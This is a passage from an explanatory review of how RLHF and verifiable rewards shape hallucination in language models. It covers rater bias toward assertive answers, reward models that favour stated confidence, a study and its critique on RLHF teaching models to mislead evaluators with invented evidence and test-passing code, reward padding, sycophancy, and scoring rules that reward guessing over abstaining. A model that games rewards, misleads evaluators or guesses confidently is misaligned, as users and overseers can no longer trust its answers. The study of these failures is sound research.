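where A is the advantage of the whole answer. Suppose the invented degree has r = −0.8 in an answer with A = 1. If removing the evidence changes the score by 0.5, w is 0.85 and the degree's tokens get about −0.5. If the score changes by only 0.05, w is 0.37 and they get about +0.3, because FARCA mostly ignores the verdict.

On Qwen2.5-3B, FARCA averaged 25.4 over four hallucination tests, against 23.2 for training on format and final answers. Spreading each claim's credit over the whole sentence reduced the average to 24.4, as did trusting every verdict fully. These differences are consistent but small.

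A reward can score each claim separately and still credit the answer as a whole. *Think Through Uncertainty*, also from 2026, describes a reward that adds up (z − ε) over all claims, where z is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and ε is a fixed penalty per claim. This reward applies only to the tokens that state claims, not to those that express confidence. With ε at 0.2, answer A scores 9 − 2 = 7 and B scores 5 − 1 = 4. The invented degree lowers A's score by 0.2, but A still scores higher than B, and because the formula produces one total, the degree is credited along with the true claims.

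### What finer feedback costs

In Wu and colleagues' study, workers took about six minutes per question either to rank four answers or to mark the errors in one, and they had the passages they needed in front of them. The students who checked claims for HalluHard took about five minutes per claim. At that pace, checking a biography with ten claims would take about 50 minutes.

Programs are cheaper but make mistakes. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) examined VeriScore, which extracts claims and checks them against web search results. When they ran it twice on the same answers, it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers. Two of the researchers also labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed with each other, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected.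 A policy trained on such verdicts would often be penalised for true statements, probably obscure ones in particular, because evidence for them is hard to find.

Policies can also earn claim rewards without becoming more accurate about anything the user asked. One reward that Amatya and colleagues tested is based mainly on S/(1 + T), where S is the number of supported claims and T is the number of all claims. Answer A would score 9/11, or 0.82. Adding ten trivial truths would raise that to 19/21, or 0.90, without removing the invented degree. In their run, 36% of the biographies contained true but irrelevant claims, and the reward rose with the number of such claims. Although the reward favors padding, this short run doesn't show that training increased it, because other policies that wrote long answers padded them at least as often.

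Adding a reward for relevance helps. When Wu and colleagues removed theirs, the average answer grew from 102 to 179 tokens as the policy copied text from the passages. The opposite risk is that the policy leaves out anything doubtful. To counter this, *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) bases a reward on a checklist of what a full answer to each question should contain.

Finer labels don't guarantee a measurable gain either. FactAlign is a training method that uses labels for sentences as well as whole answers. When Amatya and colleagues trained a model with it, the share of supported claims was slightly lower than before the training, though the differences were not significant. They ran the training once, on a reduced budget. The version released by FactAlign's developers did improve on its own starting model.

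### When one judgement is enough

Whole-answer feedback has improved factual accuracy in practice. Wu and colleagues report that their preference policy greatly reduced factual errors, even though its reward model was weak. In Xie and colleagues' experiments on Qwen, training on format and final answers achieved about 70% of FARCA's total improvement over the untrained model.

One can also argue that the problem with the two biographies is what the rater was asked. Suppose the reward is 1 for an answer with no false claims and 0 for any other. Answer A now gets 0 and B gets 1, so the update makes the invented degree less likely, even though each answer still gets a single score. The update also makes A's nine true claims less likely, but other answers that include them and leave out the degree can reverse this. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) found that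 an all-or-nothing reward of this kind reduced hallucination more than a graded one, which also gave each answer a single score. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) calls the all-or-nothing signal "sparse but robust".

The all-or-nothing rule is itself biased towards short answers. If each claim has an independent 90% chance of being true, a five-claim answer passes 59% of the time and a ten-claim answer only 35%. Wen and colleagues found that the same judgements helped more when attached to individual claims, and the all-or-nothing rule doesn't contradict that result.

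In all these experiments, the raters or programs could check an answer against a known solution, a supplied passage or retrieved evidence. Without any of these, a rater who sees an invented birthday can't tell whether the answer contains an error. Asking the rater to mark each sentence separately wouldn't help, because the rater wouldn't know which sentence was wrong.

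## Poor judgements: what raters miss and what they prefer

Whether raters' labels favour the truth depends on how many falsehoods they notice, and on what they go by when they notice nothing.

### Noise and bias

In this example, two groups of raters compare a true answer with a false one. The careless raters make the random slips described earlier and choose the true answer in 74% of comparisons. The biased raters make no random slips, but they like something about the false answer and choose the true one in only 44%. The table shows how often the true answer gets a majority as the developer collects more labels.

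| Labels | Careless raters | Biased raters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 44% |
| 5 | 89% | 39% |
| 25 | over 99% | 27% |
| 101 | over 99% | 11% |

More labels help only with errors made by careless raters. Developers rarely buy 25 labels for one pair, but training a reward model on thousands of similar pairs has much the same effect.

Checking labels by measuring how often two raters agree on the same pair detects carelessness but can miss bias. Suppose all raters catch the same 30% of falsehoods, and choose the false answer 80% of the time when they miss one. Two raters always agree about the falsehoods they catch. On the rest, both choose the false answer 64% of the time and both choose the true one 4% of the time. They agree on 78% of all pairs, which is higher than the 72.6% for InstructGPT's contractors, yet they choose the false answer in 56% of comparisons.

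Raters agree less about facts than about things they can see at a glance. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured agreement between crowdworkers using AC1, a statistic where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. AC1 was 0.94 for whether an answer refused the request and 0.64 for whether it contained a factual error, which takes much more effort to check.

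### How many errors a rater has to catch

Suppose that raters reject any answer they notice is false. When they don't notice, they judge by tone and choose the more assertive answer, which in this example is the false one, 80% of the time. If d is the share of falsehoods they detect, then

P(false answer wins) = (1 − d) × 0.8

If raters reject a false answer whenever they detect the error, and otherwise choose it 80% of the time because it sounds more assertive than the true one, then a detection rate of 40% lets the false answer win 48% of comparisons. At a detection rate of 30%, it wins 56%, and the learned reward favours it. The two answers win equally often at a detection rate of 37.5%. If raters who miss the error choose the assertive answer with probability a, this break-even rate is 1 − 1/(2a), which is 17% when a is 60% and 50% when a is 100%. Raters with no preference about tone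 will favour the truth on average if they catch any falsehoods.

Small differences around the break-even rate matter because reinforcement learning amplifies them. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a false answer that wins 56% of comparisons gets a reward 0.24 points higher than the true one's. With the drift penalty β at 0.1, the best possible policy raises the false answer's likelihood relative to the true one to 11 times its starting value. If raters catch 40% of falsehoods, that relative likelihood falls to less than half its starting value.

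Raters can therefore miss most errors and still push the policy towards the truth. But an average detection rate can hide large differences between subjects. If raters catch 70% of errors about celebrities and 10% of errors about obscure people, the average is 40%, which appears just high enough to favour the truth. Yet the false answer wins 24% of comparisons about celebrities and 72% of those about obscure people. A reward model that can distinguish the two kinds of question will penalise made-up claims about celebrities but reward them about obscure people, whom models know least about. Tools that help raters check facts would raise the detection rate, but developers would need to measure it separately for obscure subjects.

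### The errors crowdworkers miss

Hosking and colleagues tested whether assertive wording hides errors. They had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. They gave the models hidden instructions to write assertively, cautiously, simply or in complex language, and included a baseline with no such instruction. Crowdworkers checked 1,500 answers for errors, and the researchers checked 300 of them themselves. The table shows how many answers each group marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

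| Style | Crowdworkers | Researchers | Crowdworkers' rate as a share of researchers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Baseline | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The last column is a rough upper limit on the crowdworkers' detection rate, since it assumes that everything they marked was a real error. On this estimate, they caught more than half of the errors in cautious answers but fewer than one in ten in assertive ones. The break-even example assumed that tone affects only the choice between answers, but these figures suggest that it also affects whether raters notice the error. If raters detected 9% of errors and had the same 80% preference, the false answer would win 73% of comparisons.

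These estimates are imprecise. The researchers knew what they were testing, and the 300 answers were split across five styles, leaving only about 60 per style. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. Still, the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too wide to be due to chance.

The crowdworkers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google but probably had little time to do so. They earned £0.60 per pair of answers, and median pay across the study was just over £13 an hour. This suggests they spent less than three minutes checking each pair for seven kinds of error, while the HalluHard students needed longer than that to check a single claim.

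A rater's general impression can also affect judgements about facts. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer the model had written for a different prompt. The crowdworkers correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but also as less factual, although their instructions were to judge facts regardless of the request. A good impression may similarly make an answer seem more factual.

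Even the factual errors that raters notice may have little effect on their preferences. In another experiment, on 900 answers, one group of crowdworkers marked errors and another rated overall quality from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they liked. Hosking and colleagues then estimated how much each type of error lowered the quality score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less. If raters treat "I don't know" as a refusal, an invented answer can score higher than an abstention even if the developer adds no penalty for abstaining.

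Asking raters to look for specific errors before giving an overall score might help. The crowdworkers who had just marked errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely than the other group's scores did. But this may be partly because they were trying to be consistent with their own marks. Raters also still can't penalise errors they haven't found.

### Why confident answers win

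People who can't check an answer often treat certainty as evidence that it is right. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked 25 people difficult questions about the capitals of countries and showed them only the opening words of an AI system's reply, such as "I think it's". The participants had to decide whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer later. About 90% chose to look up the answer when the reply expressed doubt, while nearly 90% relied on replies that expressed certainty. Nearly 90% also relied on plain statements, such as "The answer is", which suggests that leaving out doubt wins about as much trust as expressing certainty.

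Trusting the confident answer is reasonable if confidence goes with accuracy, and in the same study it did to some extent. Nine models from 2023 answered 284 multiple-choice questions. Their answers were right 53% of the time when they expressed certainty and 32% of the time when they expressed doubt. If a rater who knows nothing about the subject compares a randomly chosen answer of each type, the confident answer will be the only right one in about 36% of pairs, and the hesitant answer in about 15%.

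If training rewards expressions of certainty, a policy can earn the reward by sounding certain about everything, and readers can then no longer use its certainty to judge which answers are right. Even before models reached that point, Zhou and colleagues found that 47% of their confident answers were wrong. They also report that raters were biased against expressions of uncertainty in the preference data that developers use for training. After comparing models at different stages of training, they identify RLHF as a key source of overconfidence.

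Quality scores in Hosking and colleagues' study also rose with assertiveness. The correlation was 0.68, but good answers may sound more assertive, so this doesn't show that assertiveness raised the scores. The hidden instructions are a better test of that. Telling models to be assertive raised quality scores slightly, and telling them to be cautious produced the lowest scores. However, the cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, which could explain much of that drop.

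Raters also preferred longer answers, as long as the answers weren't repetitive. Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kabir and colleagues that compared ChatGPT's answers to programming questions with human ones. Although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors, people preferred them to the human answers 39% of the time. Kabir and colleagues attributed this preference to the answers' length and chatty style.

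### How reward models judge confidence and facts

A reward model can learn these preferences and apply them to answers no rater has seen. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of answers from RewardBench, an established test of reward models, and added a stated confidence score to each answer. The scores were random whole numbers, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. When two copies of the same answer differed only in this score, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high score, even if the answer was the worse one in its original pair. They also chose the worse answer much more often when it had a high score and the better answer had a low one.

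The answers differ only in the added line, so the test isolates its effect. The line also makes the test somewhat artificial. Leng and colleagues note that training data for reward models generally lacks answers with explicit confidence scores, so the models probably didn't learn from raters to score a 9 above a 2. They may have extrapolated from a preference for confident wording, or they may associate high numbers with high quality because of their pretraining.

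Models trained with RLHF also stated higher confidence. On multiple-choice commonsense questions, two models trained with PPO or DPO mostly gave confidence scores near the top of the scale, while the supervised models they started from gave a wider range of scores. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which had gone through RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command at the same level of quality. Their finding is weaker evidence of RLHF's effect because the two models come from different companies and differ in many other ways.

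A model can become more confident without giving more false answers. In Leng and colleagues' main experiments, ordinary PPO generally improved accuracy but worsened calibration, with the model overstating its confidence by more. A user would see fewer errors but have less warning of the ones that remained.

One of their remedies changes the reward when the policy states its confidence. If r is the reward for the answer without the confidence score, m is a running average of recent rewards and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the new reward is

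r + 2 × (r − m) × (s − 0.5)

If the average score is 1 and an answer scores 0.5, stating 90% confidence lowers its reward to 0.1, while stating 10% raises it to 0.9. An answer that scores above average earns more with high confidence. Another remedy retrains the reward model to give higher scores for high confidence on the better answer of each pair and for low confidence on the worse one. With Llama 3 8B, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy on a set of mathematics problems by 6.44 percentage points compared with ordinary PPO, and raised accuracy by 2.73 points.

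Neither remedy requires anyone to check which answers are true, which saves work, but both rely on the existing rewards or preference labels to indicate which answers are right. If the reward model overrates an invented birthday, the new formula gives the policy extra reward for high confidence in it.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes a factuality test of how well reward models recognise false answers. It has 475 prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots. Each prompt has one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones, so choosing at random would score 25%. Some of the inaccurate answers contain a model's natural errors, and others come from models instructed to make subtle mistakes. Two language models judged each answer independently, and the team kept only the answers on which the two agreed.

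| Model used to score answers | Factuality |
|---|---|
| LMUnit (Qwen2.5 72B) | 87.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 84.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 82.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.4% |

These models are among the best on the whole benchmark as of June 2025, but even the leader gave its highest score to a false answer about one time in eight. They still did much better than the crowdworkers who overlooked most factual errors, which may suggest that reward models have largely overcome the raters' weakness.

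The test probably makes reward models look better than they are on obscure facts. Two language models had to agree about every answer, which favours errors that language models can recognise. If neither model had learned a person's birthday, an answer with an invented one would probably be excluded, or be counted as accurate if both accepted it. Deliberately planted mistakes may also contain clues that natural hallucinations lack. A reward model with 8 billion parameters beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which surely has more factual knowledge, and this suggests that the test depends on something besides knowledge.

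*RewardBench 2* also tests whether a reward model's preferences among correct answers outweigh its preference for correct answers over incorrect ones. Some questions, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", have several correct answers. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one, and if the gap between correct and incorrect answers is wider than the gaps among the correct ones. A reward model that strongly preferred "red" to "green" could push a policy harder towards "red" than away from a wrong answer. The leading models in the results table scored from about 67% to 91%.

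### Whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing

If raters reward whatever persuades them, a policy might learn to persuade rather than to be right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that developed RLFH, tested this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a story of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on example arguments, then used PPO to train one copy with a general reward model and another with a task-specific one. The general reward model was trained on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, and the task-specific one on people's judgements of answers and arguments for this task.

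In the second task, a model wrote programs. The researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they imitated how people check programs. Their evaluators typically ran two or three simple tests, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for the problem.

The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the answers about stories and 10 students to judge the programs. Evaluators had three minutes per answer, with the story in front of them, or ten minutes per program. They earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

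| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely changed. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it measures how convincing the errors were. With the task-specific reward, evaluators caught 59% of wrong answers before training and 35% afterwards, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing. According to Wen and colleagues, the trained models invented or selected evidence for wrong answers and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed simple tests.

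The programming task also shows that raters tend to make the same mistakes. The correlation between raters' verdicts and the truth was 0.49. If their mistakes were independent, the correlation between two raters would be about 0.49², or 0.24, but it was 0.63. They agreed with each other far more than their accuracy can explain, probably because they ran similar tests and missed the same bugs.

However, the training part of the experiment had serious faults. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code cut each story to about 480 tokens before giving it to the policy. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories lacked enough information to answer the questions. The reward models received no part of the story. When they reran the original code, the trained policy chose the same letter about 98%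 of the time, whatever the question. The problem was milder in the programming task, where the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the story experiment with the general reward model, giving both models the full text. They also switched to Llama 3.1, which accepts longer inputs, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas in the original experiment it fell from about 52% to about 50%. When they kept the new model and the reasoning but brought back the shortened stories and the reward model that had no access to them, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so even this version failed to reproduce the original pattern.

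Wen and colleagues told their critics that they had deliberately limited the information raters saw, because real raters can't read long documents in the time they have. The first author added that human judges in earlier research hadn't seen the full text either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help, and that the original paper never mentions these choices. ICLR published the original paper and also hosts the critique.

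The critics' case is stronger for ordinary RLHF. A developer might well have raters who can't read the source, but is unlikely to want to train a model on questions it can't answer from the text supplied. However, Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. People did accept more wrong answers from the models that Wen and colleagues trained, even if faults in the training explain why those models became more persuasive.

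In the original experiment, the policy had no way to find the right answer and the reward model couldn't check it, and training produced better arguments for wrong answers. When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story, training with a reward model based on ordinary human preferences produced a large gain in accuracy. We can't tell how much of the gain came from the policy's access to the story and how much from the reward model's, because both gained access at once. A policy asked to recall an obscure birthday is more like the one in the original experiment, since both it and the reward model may lack the fact.

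### Agreement with the user and a theory of lasting bias

Raters may also prefer answers that agree with the user. Hosking and colleagues cite Sharma and colleagues (2023), who found that optimising for human preferences can sacrifice truthfulness for sycophancy. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in released products trained on user feedback. Users may be worse judges of facts than paid raters, since they often don't know the answers to the questions they ask.

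Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, offer a theory of why such behaviour could persist even when raters prefer honesty. In their model, a policy can either agree with the user or give an honest correction, and each response has some probability of approval. The policy learns from experience but can represent approval with only one number, θ. It treats θ as the chance of approval for agreeing and 1 − θ as the chance for being honest, as if a gain for one had to be a loss for the other. If the policy agrees in a share s of its answers, the value of θ that best fits its experience is

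θ = s × p(agree) + (1 − s) × (1 − p(honest))

where p(agree) and p(honest) are the true chances of approval. The policy agrees with the user if θ is above 0.5 and is honest if θ is below 0.5.

Suppose raters approve of 60% of agreeable answers and 70% of honest ones. A policy that always agrees will set θ at 0.6 and therefore estimate only a 40% chance of approval for honesty, so it will keep agreeing. A policy that starts with a mix of answers will switch to honesty only if fewer than two thirds of them are agreeable. If raters approve of both kinds of answer less than half the time, the policy will alternate between them. It is certain to settle on honesty only if raters approve of honest answers more than half the time and agreeable ones less than half the time. A policy that estimated the two chances separately would choose honesty whenever raters approved of it more often than agreement.

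Xu and colleagues apply the same reasoning to hallucination, which they treat as conceptually equivalent. The model would then choose between a fluent invention and an accurate answer, and a policy that didn't distinguish fluency from accuracy could keep inventing even if raters approved of accuracy more often. They report that results from six model families match the predicted patterns, but their experiments test how models respond to different rewards, not how often human raters approve of false answers.

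The result depends heavily on the assumption that the policy has only one number for both responses. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model scores each answer separately, and algorithms such as GRPO compare the scores of answers the policy has written. If the policy sometimes gave an honest answer, that answer would score higher than the others and training would reinforce it.

The trap also disappears if approval means winning a direct comparison between the two responses. One response's chance of winning is then 1 minus the other's, so a single number describes both correctly, and θ equals p(agree) however often the policy agrees. The theory therefore fits such preference pairs poorly. It fits better where people approve or reject one answer at a time, as with a thumbs-up button.

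## Scoring rules that pay for guessing

Feedback can encourage a model to make up answers even if it covers every question and every fact-check is correct. For example, a program might compare a model's answers with a complete register of birthdays and give 1 point for the right date and 0 for anything else. A wrong date and "I don't know" both score 0, so the model loses nothing by guessing and will occasionally guess right.

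### Why a guess beats an abstention

Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under such a rule, whatever the model believes about the question. They assume that every question has at least one response that earns the point and that abstaining never does. Since there are finitely many plausible responses and their chances of earning the point add up to at least 1, at least one of them must have a chance above zero, and therefore a higher expected score than abstaining.

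The advantage of guessing can be tiny. A model that knows nothing about 1,000 people's birthdays and picks a date for each will get about 3 right and 997 wrong. It still beats a model that always abstains, by about 3 points to 0. Even with web search, a guess scores higher on average than an abstention when the search finds nothing.

The remedy is to deduct points for errors. Kalai and colleagues propose 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and a loss of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. If the model's best answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

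p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying this by (1 − t) gives p − t, so answering beats abstaining only when p is greater than t.

| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

(The 2025 preprint prints a penalty of 2 for the 0.75 threshold, but its own formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.)

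Older versions of the SAT and several Indian entrance exams deducted points for errors, and candidates knew the rule in advance. Kalai and colleagues want each question given to a language model to state the confidence threshold and the penalty in the same way. If the penalty is hidden, a model that guesses often does best when the penalty is small and one that abstains often does best when it is large, and developers have no agreed way to choose between them. If the question states the threshold, the best policy is always to answer only when confidence exceeds it. A tester can check whether a model does this by changing the threshold and counting right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, without asking the model for a probability.

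### What the main tests reward

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential tests to find out how common the right-or-wrong rule is. The tests included MMLU-Pro and GPQA (multiple-choice questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam (hard academic questions). Nine gave no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as "factual errors, hallucinations". An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below an answer with invented facts.

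The survey is a small sample of four leaderboards as they stood in mid-2025. Some tests outside it give credit for abstaining, and AA-Omniscience, released a few months later, subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error as well as accuracy, its main score.

In a post for OpenAI, Kalai and colleagues illustrate the rule's effect with SimpleQA results for two of the company's small reasoning models. The last four rows of this table apply different penalties to the published percentages.

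| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
| Score per 100 questions, no penalty | 24 | 22 |
| Penalty of 1 | −51 | −4 |
| Penalty of 3 | −201 | −56 |
| Penalty of 9 | −651 | −212 |

The older o4-mini scores higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini on accuracy alone. Per 100 questions, it attempted 51 more and got only 2 more right and 49 more wrong, so even a penalty of 0.05 per error would reverse the ranking. Both models score below zero under the larger penalties, so a model that abstained on every question would score higher than either. gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on fewer than half of the questions it attempted, so it guessed too often for a confidence threshold of 50%.

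### The Nature paper and the objections

The peer-reviewed version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, appeared in Nature in April 2026. It adds experiments on whether instructions about abstention change models' behavior. According to the guide to its code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, the researchers gave four frontier models all 4,326 SimpleQA questions under different abstention instructions and graded the replies with SimpleQA's own grading prompt. They used bootstrapping, which recalculates a result on many random resamples of the questions, to estimate whether the differences could be due to chance.

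This design suits the proposal to state the scoring rule in the question. A model that can use such an instruction should abstain more as the stated penalty rises, and the answers it still gives should be right more often. But the experiment uses models that are already trained, so it can't show that accuracy tests caused them to guess.

That causal claim is the easiest part of the argument to dispute, because a test is not a training reward. OpenAI concedes in its post that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The proposed link is that developers have a reason to choose training methods that raise the scores people compare. Released models offer evidence on both sides. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it was slightly less accurate on SimpleQA than its predecessor. But the website Live in the Future reports that when GPT-5.5 came out, also in April 2026, it had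 the highest accuracy yet on AA-Omniscience, at 57%, and that when it wasn't right, it gave a wrong answer nearly nine times out of ten. That comes to almost 39 wrong answers per 100 questions, which an accuracy score does not show. The site also says that the Nature paper explains why this outcome was "structurally inevitable". Kalai and colleagues argue that it is not inevitable, since a model can always abstain.

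A second objection is that penalties only remove errors the model makes with low confidence. Hu and colleagues found models that answered a question about a scientist incorrectly, even though they got the deciding fact right when asked about it separately. If a model is 95% confident in a wrong answer, it will give that answer even at a confidence threshold of 0.9.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting every response into right, wrong or "I don't know" is crude. It treats a wrong birthday and a wrong drug dose alike, and it has no category for a hedged answer or a clarifying question.

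### The same rule in human feedback

A rater who prefers a plausible date to "I don't know" applies an even worse rule than the register-checking program, because the guess now wins outright. In general, if the reward is R for a right answer, A for an abstention and W for a wrong answer, and R is greater than W, answering pays when

p > (A − W)/(R − W)

If a wrong answer and an abstention get the same score, the confidence threshold for answering is zero. If a wrong answer scores higher, as WildBench's rubric allows, the threshold is negative, and the model gets a higher score by answering even when it is sure to be wrong. Crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study lowered their quality scores more for a refusal than for a factual error, so ordinary preferences could easily produce such a reward.

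Telling raters to penalize errors helps only to the extent that they catch them. Suppose a right answer scores +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, which should set the confidence threshold for answering at 50%. If raters catch only a share d of wrong answers and give the rest +1, this threshold falls to 1 − 1/(2d). It is 33% if they catch three quarters of the errors and zero if they catch half. To restore a threshold of 50% when raters miss half of the errors, the developer would have to raise the penalty for each detected error from 1 to 3.

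Programs that check answers against a key don't have this weakness, so they are better for testing the scoring rule by itself. The experiments below therefore use rewards from these programs.

### How abstention disappears during training

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how often models decline unanswerable questions before and after reinforcement learning. They trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The test problems had no answer, for example because a necessary number had been deleted. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of one set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models also declined less often after training.

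The models were prompted to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. This instruction was evidently not enough to stop them from guessing when abstaining earned no reward.

As a remedy, the researchers replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, on which only "I don't know" earned the point. They made these by having OpenAI's o3-mini alter ordinary problems. In a manual check of a sample, about 87% of the alterations were sound. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

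| | Ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable word problems declined | 8% | 85% |
| Unanswerable factual questions declined | 9% | 99% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) right | 90% | 85% |
| Competition problems (AMC 2023) right | 57% | 50% |

The right share of unanswerable problems depends on the model. A mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters still declined almost none of the unanswerable problems at a share of 10%, and declined most of them only at about 30%. For the Qwen2.5-7B base model, a share of 50% reduced average accuracy on solvable problems from about 55% to 45%.

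Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognise the limits of their own knowledge, partly because the effect carried over from mathematics to factual questions. The evidence for this is weak. The factual questions were all unanswerable, such as where all aliens are located. They did not test the models on answerable factual questions, so a model that declined every factual question would have done even better. The reward also gives a model no reason to admit ignorance about an answerable question, because abstaining still earns 0 and a guess might earn 1. A model trained this way should still guess Adam Kalai's birthday, for example, because that question has an answer.

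### Three-valued rewards

A reward that scores wrong answers lower than abstentions addresses the problem in the birthday example. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. It trains the model with GRPO, which scores each answer relative to the others sampled for the same question.

Under a right-or-wrong reward, a group of three wrong answers and one abstention all score the same, so the model learns nothing from them. If one of the answers had been right, the abstention would have scored below the group's average, and training would have made it less likely. This reward can therefore never make abstention more likely. In the experiments, it quickly reduced the abstention rate to nearly zero.

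With the three-valued reward, the abstention in the first group has an advantage of +1.7 and each wrong answer has −0.6. In a group with two right answers, one wrong answer and one abstention, the abstention's advantage is −0.3, so training discourages abstention on questions the model usually gets right. Wei and colleagues say that abstention is penalised in every group that also contains a right answer. By their formula, it is penalised only if right answers outnumber wrong ones, which is the same 50% threshold.

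They trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on questions from CRAG, a factual test, and evaluated them on CRAG and three other tests. The table shows Llama's average over the four tests when it answered from memory:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on true answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
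| Supervised fine-tuning with "I don't know" labels | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| RLHF | 20.7% | 57.8% | 21.5% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Three-valued reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The last two rows give the cleanest comparison because only the reward differs. The right-or-wrong reward produced the most right answers but raised the share of wrong ones by 10 points over the starting model. The three-valued reward cut wrong answers by more than half, with accuracy about 1 point lower than the starting model's and nearly 6 points lower than under the right-or-wrong reward.

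The RLHF copy made fewer errors than the starting model on CRAG (35.3% against 44.5%) but more on each of the other three tests. When the researchers supplied retrieved documents, it made fewer errors than the starting model on all four.

On a set of CRAG questions that almost none of the methods could answer, the model trained with the three-valued reward and given retrieved documents abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong 15.5% of the time. Models trained only for accuracy were wrong on nearly all of them. Three different judge models gave similar results, so the improvement doesn't seem to depend on which judge is used.

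### Excessive abstention and the choice of threshold

A model can also learn to abstain too much. Wei and colleagues trained some copies of the model on labels that they changed to "I don't know" if all 256 sampled answers to a question were wrong. Before this training, the model solved 83.0% of the problems in GSM8K, a school mathematics test. Afterwards, one of these copies solved 2.4% and abstained on 91.3%, including many that the model could solve before. The copy trained with the three-valued reward solved 84.6% and abstained on 2.7%.

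The difference may be partly because the labels were fixed in advance, whereas reinforcement learning keeps comparing abstention with the model's current answers. Wei and colleagues also combined the two by giving +1 for abstaining on questions the model had failed in all 256 attempts. This did no better than the plain three-valued reward, and they suggest that the labels went out of date as the model changed during training.

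The threshold itself is a choice. Wei and colleagues kept +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one and varied the reward for abstaining. If that reward is a, answering pays when p is above (1 + a)/2. The results are for Llama on CRAG with retrieved documents:

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
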